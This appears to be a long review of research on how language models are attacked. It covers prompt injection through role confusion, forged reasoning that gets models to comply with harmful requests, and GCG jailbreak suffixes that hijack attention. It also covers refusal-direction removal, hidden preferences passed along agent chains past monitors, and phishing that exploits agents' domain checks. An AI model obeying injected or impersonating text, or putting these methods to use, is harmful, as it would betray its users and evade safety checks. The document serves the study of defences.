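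Knowing the source of a text isn't always enough to decide how to treat it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks when a company's next model will come out. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the email is only information. If the user wants the model to answer new emails, the same email implies a task that may break the company's rule against sharing project details.

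### Shortcuts that work until someone tests them

In principle, a model can easily tell who is speaking by finding the most recent role tag and reading the role name in it. This works because a properly configured system never produces a role tag's special tokens from the text of a message. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) proves that two attention layers are enough to do this, using a mechanism much like an induction circuit.

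Training gives a model little reason to learn to identify speakers by their tags, though. In ordinary conversations, the system message comes first, user messages sound like user messages, and tool output often looks like data. As long as these cues agree with the tags, a model that goes by wording or position will get the same answers as one that goes by the tags.

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on data built by Wallace's method. They then gave it system prompts with restrictions and user requests that broke them. They also added a sentence lifting the restrictions, either in the user's message, where it had no authority, or in the system prompt, where it did. The tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. Before tuning, the figures were 100%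 and 74%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to the source. It had apparently learned to refuse whenever it saw that kind of sentence.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on harmless examples to treat the user's text as data, even when it looked like an instruction. The model then resisted 90% of attacks of one type, up from 10%. But when they swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's outputs hardly changed. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared.

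Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem but exposed another. When a few general sentences came before the key instruction in the system prompt, performance on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. Changing only the position numbers the model receives, so that the key instruction seemed further from the start, also weakened the instruction's effect. The model gave special weight to the first tokens of the prompt and treated everything after them about equally.

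### How role probes work

These experiments measured only outputs, but a model's activations may represent a role correctly even when its output doesn't reflect that role. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell trained probes to read each token's role from its activation.

Training a probe on real conversations labelled by role would not isolate the effect of the tags, because tags and style go together in real conversations. The probe could score well from style alone, by classifying questions as user text and step-by-step analysis as reasoning.

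Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapping every passage in the tags of each role (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). Since the same passages appear under every label, their topic, vocabulary and style can't help the probe identify the role. They also used random filler to even out the passages' positions, because some formats place the assistant's answer after its reasoning. They left the tags' own vectors out of the training data, so the probe could learn only from how a tag changes the vectors of the text inside it.

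For a token with activation h, the probe computes

p(role | h) = softmax(W·h + b)

where W and b are what the probe learns. The probability for "user" is the token's *userness*. The one for reasoning is its *CoTness*, after "chain of thought", the usual name for the working that a model writes before its answer.

A probe trained only on tags can still respond to style. Suppose a probe chooses between "reasoning" and "user". A reasoning tag adds 2 to the log odds of "reasoning", a user tag subtracts 2, and web text has no effect of its own. Suppose also that text in the style of a model's reasoning moves the activation in the same direction as the reasoning tag, but twice as far.

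| Text | Tag | Log odds | Probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Reasoning | 2 | 88% |
| Web text | User | −2 | 12% |
| Reasoning style | Reasoning | 4 + 2 = 6 | 99.8% |
| Reasoning style | None | 4 | 98% |
| Reasoning style | User | 4 − 2 = 2 | 88% |

If the style instead moved the activation at right angles to the tag's direction, the last row would be 12%. So the probe's output on text with conflicting style and tag shows whether the model represents style and tag in the same way.

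### Style against tags

Ye and colleagues first tried this on one conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers. Without any tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% for CoTness and 2% for userness.

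They then tested 200 sets of real user messages on four models, with each model writing its own replies. Wrapping everything in tool tags imitates a typical prompt injection, in which a document contains a command that sounds like the user. If the tags determined which role the model represented, userness should have dropped to about zero.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | "Toolness" under tool tags |
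|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tags lowered "userness" by only 3 to 12 percentage points. Text in the assistant's style was even less affected, keeping 85–98% of its "assistantness". The pattern held through the layers, so later layers did not correct the role. Ye and colleagues call this *role confusion*, meaning that the model represents untrusted text that imitates a role as that role, and the text gains the role's authority.

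### From represented role to behaviour

Forged reasoning is a useful test of the last part of that claim, because a model normally acts on its own reasoning without questioning it. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests and sent them to six OpenAI models from 2025, including three versions of GPT-5. In standard tests, the models had complied with at most 4% of such requests. With the forgeries added, they complied with about 60% on average, though the GPT-5 models complied with only 17–52%. Forgeries that gave absurd reasons for complying worked almost as well as those that gave plausible ones (60% and 63%). If the models had treated the text as a user's argument, they should have found the absurd reasons less convincing.

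Another language model then rewrote the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing the style of the target model's reasoning. Success fell from 61% to 10%. Partial rewrites of the forgeries for gpt-oss-20b had effects in between:

| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replace one characteristic phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Replace clipped sentences with ordinary prose | 42% | 26% |
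| Remove the style completely | 20% | 10% |

When the researchers grouped all 626 original and rewritten forgeries by CoTness, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

A second test used the more common form of prompt injection. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a private file. The command stayed the same while the text around it varied in 212 ways, and some versions presented it as coming from the user. Over 1,000 trials, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Higher userness still went with higher success among versions that presented the command as coming from the same role. In the paper's regression, each 10-point increase in userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

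The rewriting experiment shows that style affects success, but it is weaker evidence that the represented role is the reason, because Ye and colleagues changed the text and not the activations. Rewriting a forgery could lower its CoTness and also make it less effective for a different reason. Moving the activations along the probe's direction while keeping the text the same would be a more direct test.

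### Why long system prompts lose their authority

Developers have noticed that models follow a system prompt less reliably as it gets longer, and role probes suggest an explanation. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message at the 100th token. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the prompt scored close to 100% for "systemness", and the score fell steadily with position. The tagged system message scored only about 5%. If this holds for other models, the later parts of a long system prompt don't register as system text, even when they are tagged.

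This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding about the first tokens of a prompt. The role scores also help predict how gpt-oss-20b handles ordinary disagreements between developers and users. On 160 prompts with conflicting system and user messages, the ratio of systemness to userness predicted which message the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length. A good deal of the model's choice still depends on something other than these scores.

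An instruction's position can also affect whether a model follows it, without changing the role the model represents it as having. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and varied only how they reached the model, collecting almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the models followed the first in 72–95% of the replies that followed one of them. When the lines were in separate messages, the models followed the first 23–63% of the time. Being early may make text look like a system message, but Alibaba's Qwen 3 models usually followed later messages instead, obeying a developer's policy at the start of the prompt in only 6–17% of conflicts.

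The tags had an effect too. When Laddha and colleagues put the policy last, the two gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time if it was in a real developer message, but 54–63% of the time if it was in a user message with a line of text naming the operator as its source. Position can't explain this difference, because it was the same in both cases. But a real tag did not always help. In tasks where the model had to call a tool or write a file, every model followed a policy at the start of the prompt less often when it was in the real system or developer message than when it was in labelled user text, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The cause is unclear, because the real message also contained the tool descriptions.

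### Perception or obedience?

Ye and colleagues describe the failure as one of perception, in which the activations represent the wrong source and the model acts accordingly. A model could also represent the source correctly and still follow the wrong instruction, which would be a failure of obedience. Better training on priorities won't fix the first failure, because a model that represents a web page as its user will give the page the user's priority. A clearer mark of the source, such as one built into the architecture, won't fix the second, because the model already represents the source correctly.

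Kariyappa and Suh provide the best evidence that a model can detect a conflict between instructions and still disobey the system prompt. They told Gemma-4-31B in the system prompt to answer only in English, and later had the user ask for an answer in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one harmless exchange separated the two instructions, but never when there were eight. Yet when they asked the same model to check the conversation for a conflict, it found one almost every time.

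They also read models' written reasoning to see where each failure began. Some models overlooked the system instruction, especially in long conversations. Others identified both instructions but ranked them wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety tasks mostly came after both of these stages. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the answer must not contain a secret code, then included the code in its answer. Written reasoning is, however, an imperfect record of what a model computes.

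Evidence from activations is harder to interpret. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found signals of a conflict between system and user instructions in the early layers, although the model resolved conflicts consistently only when they involved social cues such as authority or consensus. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction the model would follow, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and how the prompt presented it. Steering raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four kinds of conflict. These results show that the model represents its choice before it answers, but any model that makes a choice has to encode it, so they don't show that the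 model represents who sent each instruction.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also compared each conflict with a version that put both instructions in the user's message. Of eight models, three followed an instruction more often when it came from the system, two showed little difference, and three followed it less often. Laddha's results suggest that splitting the instructions into separate messages could by itself explain the drop in the last three models. In those results, splitting two lines into separate messages without changing their role lowered the first line's share of wins by 20 to 61 percentage points. This is a simpler explanation than the models detecting the system tag and giving it less weight.

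Other experiments leave little doubt that models use tags to some extent. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that genuine role tokens gave injected instructions much more authority than the same characters encoded as ordinary text, in three of four families of open models. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that relabelling identical content changed how often models flagged an error in it. The label's wording mattered more than the system role itself, since a label that marked the text as a memory had a much larger effect than a meaningless one.

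None of this directly contradicts the role probes, because most of it concerns different prompts. The user who asks for French isn't imitating anyone, whereas forged reasoning works by imitation. There is also evidence, independent of Ye's probes, that imitation can make models mistake who sent a piece of text. Edelman and colleagues asked Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B who had sent each part of a tool's output. The models attributed a part to the wrong sender if and only if it came from an injection that had worked on them. An attacker who expects the question can influence the answer, so this method is better suited to experiments than to defence. Both kinds of failure therefore seem to occur, and a benchmark that records only whether the model followed the right instruction can't distinguish them.

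The probes also give only limited support to the perception claim. They are linear, so they detect a role only if it corresponds to a direction, and they read the tokens inside a message. The true tag may still be available in another form, and the model can always attend to the tag itself. As with the flipped truth probes, a wrong reading along one direction doesn't prove that the model has lost the correct information.

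### Newer models and other cues

Ye and colleagues probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They also attacked commercial models, which companies have since replaced. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) rebuilt the probes for newer Qwen and Gemma models and tested whether the probes could detect attacks, with mixed results. Outside researchers can't probe closed models, so the evidence about those models comes from their behaviour.

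Edelman and colleagues tested several closed models from 2026 with tool output that imitated both the content of a user's message and the structure around it. To separate impersonation from ordinary refusals, they also had the real user make the same requests, many of them harmful. The table shows how often each model carried them out:

| Model | Request from the real user | Request from tool output posing as the user |
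|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Three of the four models treated the impostor almost exactly like the user. However, the test favoured the attacker, who could insert any characters into the tool's output. With the benchmark's default formatting, which alters some characters, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5.

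The results support role confusion but not the idea that style alone causes it. In another test, Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a message came from a tool. Some messages had misleading content with no false structure, and others had false structure around random web text. GPT-5.4 was wrong more often with misleading content than with false structure. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong with misleading content but failed with false structure. How much a model relies on each cue may vary with the wording of the question, and the researchers don't claim that any model uses a fixed mixture of cues.

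They also tested whether training against one kind of imitation helps with the other. Qwen3.5-27B initially got every misleading case wrong. They fine-tuned one copy on misleading content and another on false structure, then measured accuracy on examples of each that neither copy had seen:

| Test | Original | Trained on misleading content | Trained on false structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
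| False structure in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| False structure in other formats | 0% | 36% | 100% |

A two-layer model trained from scratch shows how this can happen. After training on ordinary conversations, it identified the sender almost perfectly by attending to the words of the message. Further training on messages with misleading words made it attend to role names instead, which solved that problem. But the training data contained no imitation markers, so relying on any marker worked as well as relying only on real ones. The model learned to rely on both, and imitation markers began to mislead it, which they had not done before.

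## Which learned correlations can an adversary exploit?

An attacker can pose as a user by imitating a user's style because models have learned to associate that style with real users. Training data contains many other correlations, and developers sometimes add more by telling a model which signs to look for. Researchers have tested whether attackers could exploit the correlations between sentence patterns and topics, numbers and preferences, matching web domains and honest emails, and a text's position and its influence on the answer. Each of these changes what some models do, with effects ranging from a different favourite animal to an email agent opening malicious links.

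### Sentence patterns and topics

A *syntactic template* is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a model's training data. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, name, verb. If most sentences with that template are about geography, a model can use the grammar as a clue to the topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answered "France" to a nonsensical question with similar grammar, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

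To study the link under controlled conditions, they created one by fine-tuning three OLMo-2 models on 21,606 short statements about facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. The wording was otherwise neutral and just connected two names, so apart from the names, only the pattern indicated the kind of fact.

The models then had to complete statements with altered wording. Synonyms kept both the grammar and the meaning, antonyms kept the grammar but reversed the meaning, and random words of the right type kept only the grammar. A paraphrase kept the meaning but changed the grammar. The researchers also put each fact into a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact. The 13-billion-parameter model got these percentages right:

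| Wording | Pattern from the same kind of fact | Pattern from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 84 | 50 |

Using the wrong pattern for the same fact more than halved accuracy on the original wording. Reversing the meaning within the right pattern made almost no difference, so the model's answers depended little on the stated relation between the two names. But accuracy fell to 13% with random words, so grammar alone wasn't enough, and the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example isn't typical of these models. The link between pattern and kind of fact was also much tighter than in ordinary text, because the training data used only one pattern for each kind of fact.

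Shaib and colleagues looked for the same link in models as released by their developers, using tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions. They didn't know which patterns each model associated with which items, so they counted a pattern as familiar for an item if the model answered the item correctly with that pattern, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then replaced some words with synonyms and tested again. On a sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with familiar patterns and 48% with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%.

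This way of sorting weakens the result, because a model that has just failed on an instruction will probably fail again after a few words change, whatever caused the first failure. Some gap would therefore appear even if grammar played no part. The researchers also call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they couldn't confirm that those models were trained on FlanV2.

The security test exploited the fact that only some kinds of task in the training data came with refusals. The researchers took 1,000 harmful requests and added to each an instruction typical of a kind of task that came without refusals. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of the original requests, 2.5% when the instruction was added at the start, and 13% when it was added at the end.

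The attack seems to depend more on particular familiar wording than on sentence structure. Replacing words in the added instruction with synonyms kept its grammar, so it should have made little difference if grammar caused the drop in refusals. With synonyms, however, the model refused 36% of the requests, about the same as with a paraphrase (35%). Antonyms and random words, which also kept the grammar, brought refusals down to about 20%. Instructions typical of mathematics tasks had mixed effects at the start of the prompt and raised refusals to between 49% and 79% at the end.

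A lower refusal rate also doesn't measure how much useful help an attacker gets, since a model that doesn't refuse may still give a poor answer. Shaib and colleagues report individual examples of avoided refusals for OpenAI's models, but no rate. They didn't test models that reason before answering.

### Numbers that carry a preference

Suppose a system prompt tells a model that it loves a certain number and thinks about it all the time. When a user asks for the model's favourite animal, the model becomes more likely to name certain animals, although the prompt mentions none. Researchers call this *subliminal prompting*. It grew out of a 2025 training experiment in which Cloud and colleagues gave a model a system prompt about loving owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the model on those lists, and it came to prefer owls too.

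*Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning* (Zur et al., 2025) proposes an explanation based on the last step of the model's computation, where each token's score is the dot product of the final vector and that token's row in the unembedding matrix. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the vector has dimensions, so the rows can't all be perpendicular. Suppose the row for "owl" is (1, 0), the row for "cat" is (0.8, −0.6) and the row for some number is (0.6, 0.8). Moving the final vector one unit along the number's row raises the number's score by 1, but it also raises the score of "owl" by 0.6 and leaves "cat" unchanged. This is *token entanglement*, where making one token more likely in this way also favours another.

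If this explains the effect, the similarity between an animal's row and a number's row should predict how much the number makes the model favour the animal. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested this with 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens. The average correlation was 0.188 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Correlations of this size correspond to roughly 4% and 1% of the variation, so row similarity predicts little in either model.

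Velmurugan then used patching to find where in the network the number's influence reaches the answer. He copied the vector at the last position from one prompt (the donor) into another that differed only in the number (the recipient). A regression over 128 pairs of numbers measured how far the animal's score followed each prompt:

score after patching = α + β × donor's score + γ × recipient's score

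The patched vector determines the preference completely if β is 1 and γ is 0, and it has no effect if β is 0 and γ is 1.

| Depth of the patch | 8B, β | 8B, γ | 70B, β | 70B, γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.007 | 0.989 |
| 50% | 0.038 | 0.943 | 0.773 | 0.189 |
| 75% | 0.592 | 0.435 | 0.938 | 0.072 |
| About 90% | 0.780 | 0.244 | 0.948 | 0.061 |
| About 97% | 0.974 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.020 |

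Halfway through the larger model, the vector at the last position already carries most of the number's influence, while halfway through the smaller model it carries almost none. This difference in timing doesn't mean that the larger model is easier to influence. Velmurugan also measured whether numbers that favour an animal become more likely when the system prompt is about loving that animal. The correlation was weak in both models (0.11 in the smaller and 0.08 in the larger).

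Together, the results make it unlikely that overlapping output rows are the whole explanation. In the larger model, those rows predict less, and the computation before them settles the preference earlier. Because the patching replaces the entire vector, it doesn't show what in the vector carries the preference.

Two small Qwen3 models showed no positive link between numbers and animals. Qwen3 splits a three-digit number into three tokens, so Velmurugan scored all three in order and got correlations of about −0.05. When he averaged the score per token and pooled numbers of one, two and three digits, the correlations rose to 0.10 and 0.23, but this came entirely from differences between short and long numbers and disappeared when he controlled for length. The Qwen models also differ from Llama in size and training, so the comparison can't show that splitting numbers into several tokens removes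 the effect.

A rival explanation is based on the shift that a system prompt causes in a model's activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations under a system prompt about loving an animal with its activations under a neutral one, and used the average difference as a steering vector. When they removed this vector while the model wrote lists of numbers, training on the lists no longer passed on the preference. When they added the vector instead of using the system prompt, training on the lists did pass it on. The vector affects whatever the model writes, including numbers, so it can leave traces in text unrelated to animals. They also cite a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that training on lists without entangled tokens still transfers the preference. However, both results concern training and use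 a system prompt that names the animal, so they don't directly explain why a prompt about a number would make a model favour owls.

### Preferences that spread between agents

A changed favourite animal is harmless, but an attacker could use the same effect to influence one agent and, through it, others. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thought Virus* with a chain of six agents, all running Qwen2.5-7B. They first tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers in a system prompt and selected those that most strongly led the model to favour a target animal, such as 613 for lions. They gave the first agent a system prompt about favouring the number and asked it to pass on its enthusiasm. Each agent then wrote a message to the next.

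After 20 such conversations, the researchers sampled 200 answers from each agent about its favourite animal. They discarded conversations that mentioned the target animal, which were fewer than 1% of the total. All the agents named the animal more often than they had before the conversation, though the effect weakened with each step along the chain. Conversations about randomly chosen numbers also made the animal more likely, so much of the increase may come from having any conversation about a number. The difference between the effects of selected and random numbers is therefore a better measure of the hidden influence than the total increase.

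This is consistent with Velmurugan's results for Qwen, because he measured the average link across all numbers, whereas Weckbecker and colleagues selected the strongest of 1,000. A few numbers can have a strong effect on one animal even if there is no general pattern.

The attack has practical limits. The links between numbers and animals differ from model to model, so a chain of agents running on different models might not pass the preference on. The agents also discuss the number openly, so a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour might flag several agents praising 613, though one that searches for mentions of lions would miss the attack. The researchers also report that influencing one agent in this way can make others answer a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions less truthfully, which is closer to real harm than a preference for lions.

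By contrast, the agents in *Mind Viruses* (2026) spread goals and ideologies openly, by persuading one another. Some agents saved the ideas in files, so the ideas persisted after the agents' context was cleared. The ideas did not spread to agents given an explicit warning about self-propagating ideas. Such a warning would be harder to write for a preference that appears in none of the messages.

### Signs that an email is legitimate

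An attacker can exploit a model's trust in a sign that is easy to fake, even without a hidden link between tokens. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) studied this in agents that read an email and decide on their own whether to follow its link or block it. The study tested 11 models with ten system prompts on 2,000 emails, or 220,000 decisions in total. Half the emails were phishing, which tries to trick people into giving up passwords or other access. A language model wrote the text of the emails, but the phishing links were real and came from public lists of malicious sites.

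GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when the system prompt told it to put security first, and 97% when the prompt described an efficient assistant who avoids delays. No attacker wrote the second prompt, and a company could easily choose something like it. With the security-first prompt, however, the models also blocked an average of 57% of legitimate emails.

Litvak then looked for an instruction that would catch phishing without blocking so many legitimate emails. The best sign he found was whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. A message from a free email account with a link to an unrelated site fails this check. When told to rely on this check, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate ones.

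The instruction worked because the domains matched in 984 of the 1,000 legitimate test emails but in only 73 of the 1,000 phishing emails. A matching email was therefore legitimate 984 times out of 1,057, or 93% of the time. But an attacker can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both the sender's address and the link. If every attacker did so, a matching email would be legitimate only 984 times out of 1,984, or about half the time, and a model following the instruction would still trust it. Litvak calls this *signal inversion*, in which the attacker finds out which sign the defence relies on and supplies it.

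The 73 phishing emails with matching domains show the effect. The table gives the average percentage of phishing that the 11 models caught:

| System prompt | Ordinary phishing | Phishing with matching domains |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 55 | 81 |
| Security first | 93 | 97 |
| Check whether the domains match | 85 | 43 |
| Check the domains and beware of deceptive content | 92 | 47 |

Without special instructions, the models caught a larger share of phishing emails with matching domains than of ordinary phishing emails. Litvak thinks the models had already learned to associate matching domains with legitimate email, and that the instruction made them prioritize this sign. The first row suggests they didn't rely on the association until a developer told them to. The vulnerability therefore came largely from the prompt, though the models' training may have made them more likely to follow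 the rule.

The instruction could also make a good detector worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of all phishing when averaged across the six general prompts, but 75.4% with the domain check. It had apparently stopped weighing other signs, though the prompt contained no instruction to ignore them.

In Litvak's breakdown of 281 longer explanations that models gave for letting the 73 emails through, 65% cited consistent domains, although the paper's text gives the share as 98%. In about a tenth of these explanations, the model noticed something suspicious, such as an odd web address, but dismissed it because the domains matched. With the domain check, Qwen3 235B still caught 94.5% of these emails, while GPT-4o-mini caught 30.1%. Because there were only 73 emails, each of these figures has a margin of error of 10 to 12 percentage points.

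Litvak tried to fix the instruction by letting the model block emails that looked suspicious even when their domains matched. GPT-4o-mini then caught 77% of the 73 emails and blocked 8% of legitimate ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 96% but blocked 68% of legitimate emails, which would make it useless as an email assistant. Even with this version, ten emails got past three of the models. When he ran those ten again, each model let at least seven through. The emails didn't contain the information that would have exposed them, such as the age of the domain.

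The domain check would also block much more legitimate email in practice than in the main test. People often send links to shared documents or video meetings hosted on another company's site. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails of this kind, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72%. All the legitimate emails were synthetic, so the exact rates may differ in a real inbox.

### The refusal direction

Safety training also teaches a model to associate harmful requests with refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that open chat models represent much of this association along one direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activations made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

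Removing the direction means subtracting an activation's component along it, as in the first step of Minder and colleagues' formula for switching between context and memory. This leaves everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged, so the model can still understand the request and write a competent answer.

An attacker who has the model's weights can make this change directly, but one who can only write prompts has to weaken the signal by adding text. Several studies found that jailbreaks move the vector at the last position away from directions associated with harmfulness, but they didn't trace how the attacker's text does this.

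### Suffixes that dominate the last position

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traced the mechanism behind a well-known family of attacks called GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. In these attacks, a program searches for a suffix, a string of tokens placed after a harmful request to make the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The suffix is usually gibberish. The full sequence contains the request, the suffix, and then the role tags that end the user's message and open the assistant's. The model begins its answer from the last of these tags.

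Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix leaves the signs of a harmful request intact in the request's own vectors. The suffix can only affect what later positions take from the text.

Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B. In the first, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and prevented the final role tags from attending to the suffix. The jailbreaks then consistently failed. Cutting the suffix's connection to other positions caused only occasional failures. Cutting the connection to the role tags stopped most of the attacks even when the researchers wrote the agreeable opening of the answer themselves, so the suffix does more than produce a first word such as "Sure".

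Next, they paired each successful attack with a failed one on the same request. They copied the attention outputs at the role tags from the successful attack into the failed one, leaving the prompt unchanged. Most of the failed attacks then worked. This is strong causal evidence that the model's decision depends on the attention outputs at those few positions.

To measure how much of it comes from the suffix, they defined a *dominance score*. The attention output at a position is a sum of contributions from all the tokens so far. If c is the contribution of one part of the prompt and y is the total, then

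dominance = (c · y) / ‖y‖²

The scores for all parts of the prompt add up to 1. Suppose the request contributes (0, 1) and the suffix (3, 0), for a total of (3, 1). The suffix then has a dominance of 9/10 and the request 1/10.

In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other text in the same place, including formatting instructions, historical facts and a handwritten jailbreak. In some layers, nearly all of the attention output at the last tag came from the suffix and almost none from the request, which plausibly explains why the refusal signal is weak there. In normal use, the text just before the answer is the end of the user's request, so discounting it would seldom improve the model's answers.

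The suffixes often worked on requests other than the one the program had used to find them. Most of the 1,200 suffixes succeeded on more than 2% of 741 harmful requests, and the best succeeded on 20–60%. The more requests a suffix worked on, the more it tended to dominate the last position. Ben-Tov and colleagues could use this to make the suffixes work on up to five times as many requests. They could also suppress this dominance, which at least halved the attack's success.

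Handwritten jailbreaks had much lower scores, so attention hijacking can't explain jailbreaks in general. A role-play scenario, for example, may work mainly by changing which persona the model adopts. The models in the study were small, with 2 billion parameters in the main analysis and at most 8 billion in the rest. Searching for a suffix normally requires the model's weights, which attackers don't have for commercial models, although a suffix found on one model may sometimes work on another.

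### Different kinds of "good"

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found that some models conflate moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very moral to very immoral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set, they kept the grammar unchanged and added an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch.

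Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but in Qwen2.5-7B the correlation was about 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water that contained a small error. Its ratings of economic value had a correlation of 0.73 with its moral ratings and only about 0.3 with the objects' prices. Morality influenced the model's ratings of grammar and economic value, but grammar and price hardly affected its moral ratings.

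The same confusion appeared in the activations. Cho and colleagues computed a direction for morality and reversed each activation's component along it by subtracting that component twice. The correlation between Qwen's ratings of economic value and prices then rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Moral information had apparently been interfering with the model's judgement of economic value. Subtracting the component only once, which deletes it, didn't give reliable results, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

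Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the confusion. The correlation between morality and grammar fell to between 0.06 and 0.16 in all 11 models that had shown a clear effect. The correlation between morality and price was harder to remove. It remained significant in four of 19 models, and in Gemma 3 4B it fell only from 0.89 to 0.80. Giving the models worked examples instead made the confusion between morality and grammar worse in ten of the 11 models. The largest closed models in the study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed almost no confusion even without step-by-step reasoning, but the small GPT-5.4 Nano did confuse morality with price.

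A seller might try to use this by adding a charitable story to the description of an item a model has to value. But Cho and colleagues didn't test any attacks, and their models rated sentences rather than deciding what to pay.

### Which effects amount to security harm?

The phishing results are the closest to a practical attack. The attacker needs only an email and a cheap domain, and the security failure occurs as soon as the agent follows the link. The main uncertainties are how often real companies give their agents such a narrow rule and how the rates would change with newer models and real email.

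Optimised suffixes also cause demonstrated harm by getting safety-trained models to produce harmful answers. The evidence for their mechanism is stronger than for any of the other correlations, since blocking one connection stops the attack and restoring that connection's effect brings the attack back. The threat is greatest for open models, but anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusal direction, so a suffix matters most when it works on a model whose weights the attacker can't change.

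The evidence that an adversary can exploit the link between sentence patterns and refusals is mixed. One familiar instruction nearly eliminated refusals in a 7-billion-parameter model, which is a real weakness in that model. But variants with different wording give little reason to think an attacker could choose a sentence pattern by its grammar and expect it to work elsewhere.

Subliminal prompting is still mainly a laboratory effect. In all of Weckbecker and colleagues' experiments, the attacker controlled the first agent's system prompt. Someone with that access could usually give the agent harmful instructions directly, so the hidden route would be useful only if it got past monitoring that catches those instructions. Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that an attacker might instead start the chain through an ordinary message, but they did not test this.

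## What can code-level controls guarantee?

The attacks described so far change what a model computes from its prompt. Code-level controls don't alter that computation, but they limit what the rest of the system does with the result. An agent without an email tool can't send email, whatever instructions it finds in a document. Most useful agents need such tools, though, so the software has to restrict which calls go through. The best current designs can guarantee that a document never adds a step to an agent's task, but not that the information the agent takes from the document is true.

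### Why SQL injection has a fix

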